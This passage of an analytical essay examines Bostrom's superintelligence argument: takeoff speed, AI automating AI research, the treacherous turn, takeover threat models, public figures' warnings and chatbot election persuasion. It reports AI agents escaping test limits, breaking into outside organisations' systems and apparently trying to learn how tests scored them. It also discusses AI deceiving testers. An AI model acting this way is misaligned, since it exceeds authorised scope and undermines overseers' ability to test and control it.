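The top row reproduces the figures that Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months. That is physically impossible, so the model must fail before then. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Even the top row is therefore only a moderate takeoff. A fast one would need about 500 times as much effort at the start, which would shorten the 18 months to about a day.

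Thorstad thinks Bostrom gives too little reason to expect the top row. Some of Bostrom's suggestions are plausible but modest. For example, an AI could learn a lot by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and hasn't become superintelligent. Other suggestions, such as a single brilliant software insight, mostly restate the hope that an explosion will happen. A reading group commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly objected that spare hardware and unread data can each give a system only a one-off boost, so the case for a fast rise must depend on a huge increase in optimization power.

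Bostrom's historical evidence comes from computer hardware. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. This weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. Bostrom's formula counts units of improvement, and a doubling near the end of that period added about a million times as many transistors as one at the beginning, so each unit still became much easier despite the extra research.

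Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves, and this does weaken Bostrom's case. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains.

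Thorstad also gives more general reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find, as they did in medicine, where a billion dollars of research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If a process has ten equally long steps and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, it becomes only ten times faster. And rapid growth often stops. A 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has since slowed.

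### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Thorstad invited believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and they now have a candidate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview three years later, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At that rate, the length doubled roughly every four and a half months. But spending on computing power also soared over those years, so exponential progress could simply reflect exponential effort, and task length isn't the same as intelligence.

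AI companies say their systems have begun to do some AI research themselves. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

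Independent evidence is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. The most capable models don't seem to have improved faster in 2026 either. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In Bostrom's terms, if AI is adding optimization power and the rate of improvement is steady, recalcitrance must be rising, as in the bottom row of the table. That conclusion is tentative, because AI took on much of this work only a few months ago and equal gains on the index may not represent equal gains in intelligence.

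This evidence supports part of Bostrom's fourth premise, that machines can help to improve themselves, but it doesn't yet support the claim that improvement becomes explosive. Defenders of the premise think it soon will. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Alexander, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on an explosion. In their book's central story, an AI acquires money, computers and human helpers well before it makes itself much smarter.

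### One winner or many

Whether a single system could dominate depends on how its lead compares with the time it takes to become superintelligent. Suppose a rival starts one year behind. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) falls, the rival has an intelligence of only 1.7 when the leader reaches 1,000. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rival has reached about 630 by then, which is close enough to matter in any struggle.

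The first case could produce a singleton, with the leading AI in charge. If that AI obeyed its owners, they could use its lead to seize power. The second case would probably lead to what Bostrom calls a multipolar outcome, in which several powers with advanced AI coexist and compete.

Competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a multipolar world in which employers can copy digital workers cheaply, so wages fall towards the cost of running a machine. People without property would depend on charity or the state. Competing AI systems might also merge or fight until one was left, so a multipolar world could still end in a singleton.

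Thorstad recognises that some newer arguments for AI takeover don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they have more to prove. A slower rise gives rivals time to compete and people time to learn and react. Less powerful machines would have to rely on abilities such as hacking, persuasion and making money, and the arguments need to show how these could lead to permanent control of humanity. By comparison, he says, even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a machine, unlike a nuclear weapon, could plan and recover from setbacks. But he is right that listing dangerous abilities doesn't explain how a machine would use them to take control.

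### Would tests reveal the danger?

Developers could try to avoid this by testing a machine thoroughly before giving it any power. Bostrom uses his example of a machine whose goal is to calculate pi to explain why that might fail. While people control the machine's electricity, its best strategy may be to help them. If it later predicts that it could calculate more digits by destroying the human species, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal has not changed.

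Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in lesser roles, where a system that took instructions too literally would already have failed. They regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can look for before and after release. The argument about literal instructions applies less well to a deceptive system, which would understand what people wanted and do it during the tests.

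Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that people may get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure, but a method for controlling AI has to work on the first system capable of overpowering its makers, and they will have practised only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

The treacherous turn makes the whole argument difficult to test, since a safe machine and a patient, dangerous one would behave identically. Testing still has some value, because faking good behaviour consistently takes skill. Good behaviour from a system too weak to have that skill is some evidence of good goals, though the same behaviour from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

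### Is power the real issue?

Narayanan and Kapoor think Bostrom's argument is wrong to start from intelligence. In an essay summarised by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they propose splitting intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. A machine can be very capable but have little power if people limit what it may do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to be supervising AI.

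They also expect AI to change the world over decades, because inventing something is only the first stage. Companies must turn the invention into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast. According to figures Narayanan cites, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it assists with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but official projections now show the profession growing for decades.

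Some evidence from 2026 fits this view. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

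In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to self-improving AI. They say that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Their critics see that possibility as decisive. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to produce models so capable that any list of things AI can't do will stop mattering. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that events would move much faster than human institutions can handle, leaving little time for deliberation or trial and error. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says the two sides disagree mainly about whether capability leads to power. One side thinks it does so almost automatically, while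 the other thinks institutions can prevent it. dkalish also expects the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China to weaken the barriers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology.

Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden transformation of the economy, but weaker evidence against a takeover. Hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly because they have rules, customers and habits. A machine that broke into computers or stole money wouldn't have to wait for them. The companies that build AI, where self-improvement would begin, are also among its quickest adopters.

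The disagreement over power also matters for democracy. Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments. He would rather protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press, and make society more resilient to all kinds of shocks. But if superintelligence rises as fast as Bostrom thinks it could, resilience may come too late, because it depends on surviving the first shock.

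### AI agents outside their limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Several incidents in 2026 make that look too confident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the limits of their test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it was about a week after the attack that OpenAI worked out its own agents were probably responsible, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then. Also in July, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests.

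These incidents give some support to instrumental convergence. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Nobody had given them the goal of breaking into a company, and they apparently did so as a means to another end. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits Bostrom's expectation that more intelligent agents will notice more of these opportunities, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

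The incidents have little bearing on the orthogonality thesis, because wanting a good score is an ordinary product of training, not a bizarre final goal. They don't demonstrate a treacherous turn either, because the agents misbehaved during tests, while people could still stop them. A machine following the strategy Bostrom describes would have waited. Testing has also prevented at least one release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. None of the agents came close to a decisive strategic advantage, since people at the companies involved traced and contained them.

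## What did Hawking, Musk and other public figures say, and how much weight does it carry?

Many people know Bostrom's argument only through a famous person's one-line warning. These public figures usually said more than the headlines suggested, and several were as hopeful as they were afraid.

### Hawking's best and worst thing

In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, named after a film then in cinemas. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They hoped AI would help to end war, disease and poverty, but feared weapons that choose their own targets, economic upheaval and, further off, machines that improve themselves until they can outwit markets,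 scientists and political leaders. They wrote that AI's effect depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. The short-term question matters for democracy, which could end if the wrong people control AI, while a complete loss of control could end humanity.

Hawking may not have drafted the article. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) guessed that Tegmark wrote the draft, because an earlier piece by Tegmark was very similar in content and style.

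Hawking's most quoted sentence came that December, when the BBC asked him about his new speech software, which learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014), he found such simple AI very useful but thought full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and people couldn't compete because biological evolution is slow.

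Hawking explained himself better in answers to questions on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) republished as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He wrote that the real risk is competence, not malice, and gave the example of someone building a hydroelectric dam who doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. He declined to say when such a machine might arrive and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know.

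In October 2016, Hawking opened a research centre in Cambridge with a speech that the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* prints in full. He said that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He hoped that it would help eradicate disease and poverty and repair some of the damage that industry has done to nature. He feared autonomous weapons, economic disruption, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and machines with a will that conflicts with ours.

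He repeated most of this by video at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2017. Despite its headline, The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* (2017) also reports him saying that he was "an optimist" and that AI could work in harmony with people. His mood seems to have varied. Only a week earlier, he had told the magazine *Wired* that AI would eventually replace humans altogether, according to Detrick's *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (2017).

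### Musk's warnings and companies

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted two warnings in August 2014, which Pasick (2014) reprinted in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In one, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he hoped people weren't just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but said this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. That October, he asked governments to begin regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

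IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'* mentions that Musk had earlier invested in Vicarious, a company trying to give machines human-level vision, language and movement. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others as a nonprofit meant to develop AGI safely for everyone's benefit. He left in 2018.

In March 2023 Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark had helped found. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said that unelected technology leaders must not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Musk had registered a new AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July as xAI.

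Musk has also made large promises. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary and that people would receive a "universal high income", which he distinguished from a basic one. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, and in 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that it was 20%. The two views are compatible, since he thinks a good outcome is much more likely than annihilation. Hawking had earlier written on Reddit that everyone could live in luxury if the wealth produced by machines was shared, but that most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

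### Terminator or Star Trek

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission for profit, and testified in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all". Musk said he hoped for an outcome like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. He also said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

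Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She also observed that Musk, despite the risks he described, was creating a company "in the exact same space".

Much of the evidence concerned who would control AGI. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control it, however good that person's intentions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge. Musk said he could have founded OpenAI as an ordinary company but had deliberately chosen a charity.

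In May 2026 the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. Fortune (2026) explains that the jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also didn't decide whether AI is dangerous. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, adds that Musk's competition claims were still pending in August and that a mediator was trying to settle the whole case. His companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over competition between chatbots. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported in November that the judge there had set a trial for 15 March 2027.

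### Gates, Hinton and the open letters

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. He sounded calmer in July 2023, when he published an essay called *The risks of AI are real but manageable*.

Geoffrey Hinton became more worried about AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital system can each learn something different and immediately share it, which brains can't do. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction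 within 30 years.

Later in May 2023, Hinton, Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. This single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't say how AI might kill everyone, how likely this was or what governments should do, so people who disagreed on those questions could still sign it.

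Later letters asked for more. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that companies knew far more about the risks than they told the public, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. Its mixed group of signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

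In September 2026 some heads of AI laboratories called for slower development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that his company had held back a model.

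### How many arguments are there?

Several of these public figures praised the same book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so their opinions don't each count as independent evidence for its claims. Musk recommended it when he warned about AI in 2014, though he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Gates recommended Bostrom's book too. Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

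Hawking drew less on the book, since his newspaper article appeared about two months before it. The article credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and Vinge with the word "singularity". It names Bostrom's institute at Oxford but not Bostrom. On Reddit, Hawking said that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in plainer words. He credited Omohundro with the claim that such an AI would seek survival and resources.

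Hawking also seems to have borrowed from an optimist, Rollo Carpenter, who created a chatbot called Cleverbot. While explaining why he was betting on a good result, Carpenter said in the BBC's 2014 report that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would infinitely help them, ignore them or destroy them. Hawking said almost exactly the same thing in Lisbon three years later.

Hawking's remarks about the few oppressing the many, and about owners who refuse to share, are more original. Bostrom had described a small group using a superintelligence to rule the world, but Hawking's scenario could happen without one, as long as some people own the machines and others don't. These remarks also bear most directly on democracy, though newspapers gave them far less attention than his warning about the end of the human race.

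Musk's most original contributions are his remedies. In court he described the brain implants made by his company Neuralink as a route to AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis", and SpaceX as life insurance for life as we know it. Thorstad's doubts about settlers on Mars apply to the claim about SpaceX. When Musk launched xAI, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would protect humanity because people are interesting. But interest doesn't ensure protection, since people find laboratory mice interesting and still experiment on them.

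Hinton's testimony adds more, because he reached his view partly through his own technical work and changed his mind publicly.

### What do the speakers know?

In Cambridge, Hawking said that there was no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can. A physicist is well placed to say that no known law of nature forbids superhuman machines, but that shows only that they are possible. Expertise in physics adds little weight to claims about what goals a machine would have or who would own it.

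Russell and Hinton know far more about how AI works, but an argument about takeover also depends on computer security, economics and politics. Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists likewise required knowledge beyond AI, and he understood the technology better than he understood hospitals. AI experts disagree among themselves. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, but Bengio signed the extinction statement, while LeCun has dismissed the fear as nonsense. At the Cambridge launch, Margaret Boden, who had studied AI for decades, warned instead that AI's limitations "present grave dangers given uncritical use".

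Musk has had a close view of several AI companies, but his predictions of when AI will surpass humans have been poor. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In April 2026 he told the jury that this might happen as soon as 2027. He has also not published a calculation behind his odds of annihilation, so the 20% is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

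Company leaders and their staff can speak with authority about what their own systems do. When OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, they told the public something no outside philosopher could have. The employees' letter is a reminder that a lack of such admissions proves little, because people who know of a problem may not be free to describe it.

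### Who gains from a warning?

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's main AI research team, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would burden competitors who give their models away. Warning that AI could end the world may also attract investors, because it makes the technology sound powerful enough to be very profitable. AP reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was worth $852 billion and that Brockman's share was worth about $30 billion.

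Companies also have reasons to play down danger. Fear can put off customers and lead to strict laws, and firms that give their models away benefit if people think the risk is exaggerated. Ng and LeCun have had business interests in AI too. Altman's 2015 warning came several months before OpenAI existed, so he can't have written it to protect the company's position, although he may have had other motives.

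Hawking had no comparable business to promote, but he did have ties to the cause that his 2014 article didn't disclose. The article praised four institutes that study such risks. One of them, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), listed Hawking, Russell and Tegmark among its advisers. Hawking later joined the scientific advisory board of another, the Future of Life Institute. An AI company that detects fraud invited him to speak in Lisbon. Russell charged $5,000 an hour as an expert witness for Musk, and told the court that a "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. He had been warning about AI since at least 2014, so the fee doesn't explain his opinion.

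A warning deserves more trust when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton left a senior position at Google to speak. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of how seriously the company takes the danger than Altman's agreement with Amodei, because it meant giving up a planned release.

### Warning while building

Musk can hardly avoid the charge of hypocrisy, because he is building AI himself while estimating a 20% chance that it will kill everyone. No regulator would license an aeroplane with that chance of killing its passengers, and for a population of about eight billion it means an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives.

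Musk has said that AI will arrive whether or not he takes part, and that he would rather participate than watch. Anthropic defends this position more fully in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders, partly because researchers need access to the most advanced systems to study some safety problems that appear only there. Someone can sincerely hold this view and still fear extinction, and the warning could be true even if the person giving it were a hypocrite.

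The trouble with the defence is that every new competitor can use it. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to emphasise safety more. Musk then started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each company could claim it would be more careful than the others, but each also gave its rivals another reason to hurry. This is the race that Russell described to the court.

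A developer that is racing only because others are should welcome a binding rule that slows everyone equally. OpenAI went some way towards this in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Amodei's evaluators are a smaller step, since they would let outsiders see the danger but not necessarily stop it. Companies could slow the race by coordinating, but without a law, unelected technology leaders would still decide its pace. Musk and his fellow signatories had wanted to keep that decision out of such leaders' hands in 2023.

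## Is AI already damaging elections and public debate?

Most warnings from public figures are about machines that nobody has built yet, but one part of the fear, damage to elections, can be checked now. Campaigns, foreign governments and pranksters already have AI that can imitate a politician's voice or argue with a voter. This technology could damage an election in at least four ways, and each needs separate evidence.

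| Mechanism | How it could do damage | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated images and voices | Voters believe a candidate said or did something that never happened | People who saw the fake believed it, and voted differently from similar people who didn't see it |
| Personal persuasion by chatbots | AI argues with voters one at a time, better than people can | Experiments find lasting changes of mind, and voters have such conversations outside experiments |
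| Swarms of fake accounts | Invented people make a view look popular or a story look well sourced | Investigators trace the accounts to one operator, and real people see and believe them |
| Doubt about genuine recordings | Politicians dismiss true evidence as fake | Voters stop believing genuine recordings, or excuse politicians who deny them |

A count of fakes, accounts or dollars shows only that somebody tried.

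### The 2024 elections

Many people expected the 2024 US presidential race to be the "first AI election". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that experts warned AI could flood voters with fabricated evidence of fraud and with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of real people. In January 2024, for example, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won the primary, although his name wasn't on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in.

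Nobody has shown that fakes like this decided the presidential race, and sceptics conclude that the alarm was exaggerated. They mainly argue that demand for misinformation, rather than supply, limits its influence. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen could already find plenty of stories to support that belief, and an old photograph with a false caption works as well as a deepfake. People who don't want to believe it mostly don't look for such stories. If attention and willingness to believe are the limit, making falsehoods easier to produce will win few new believers.

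Research on ordinary campaigning supports the sceptics, because even professional persuasion changes few votes. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The argument is weaker for messages that people don't choose to receive, such as the phone call in New Hampshire. The result in 2024 also doesn't rule out a small effect. A shift of half a point could decide a close race, but it would be undetectable among all the other causes of a national result. The sceptics were also mainly discussing fake content that people look at or read, whereas an AI that answers a voter's objections might change what the voter is willing to believe.

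### Conversations that move voters

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change how people planned to vote during three national elections, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. They recruited 2,306 citizens for the American experiment, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Each person said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one of the two. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and the participants knew an AI would try to persuade them.

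*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points.

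Someone can feel a little warmer towards a candidate and still vote against them, so a point on this scale is not equivalent to a percentage point of the vote. Rand gave a more direct measure, reported in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed how they intended to vote.

The American effect was probably smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. This explanation fits another experiment Vargiu and Nai mention, in which chatbots produced shifts of more than 10 points among Massachusetts voters considering whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. AI persuasion may therefore matter most in contests that get little attention, such as local elections and referendums on unfamiliar questions.

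In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

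| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points.

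The last row of the table shows that tailoring propaganda to each individual, as in Avin's dystopia, hardly made it more persuasive in these experiments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. The finding on interactive messages conflicts with the result above, but that experiment had 77,000 participants and was better able to detect a difference of three points.

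Less reassuringly, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. They added a second program that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore use such a model to avoid whatever limits the big companies put on their chatbots.

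### AI against champion debaters

A chatbot that is more persuasive than an advertisement might still be less persuasive than a good human canvasser. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review) that bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Its current version covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people whom the chatbots and humans tried to persuade weren't told whether their partner was human.

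The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as human persuaders. The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations each. Another group of persuaders came from a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to be the most persuasive.

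| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

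The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', the number of claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI has no special understanding of human weakness. It also means the result may not apply to spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words in a second.

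In the final experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. But giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

Most of the persuasion wore off within five to ten months. In September 2026 the researchers again contacted participants from the first three experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate check on the charity experiment found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. By comparison, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained one month after the 2025 experiments. A campaign would therefore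 do best to save its chatbots for the last weeks before a vote, when opponents and fact-checkers also have the least time to answer.

### More claims, less truth

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample, and found that 81% were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

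The most persuasive set-ups made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A voter talking to one of the most persuasive chatbots would therefore get six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one from the average chatbot.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre España also emphasises that neither the *Science* nor the *Nature* paper says inaccurate information persuades better. According to Waldron, Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and makes some up.

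The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may be avoidable. One training method in the 2025 experiments raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. A company that cared about accuracy could probably build a persuasive model that rarely made false claims.

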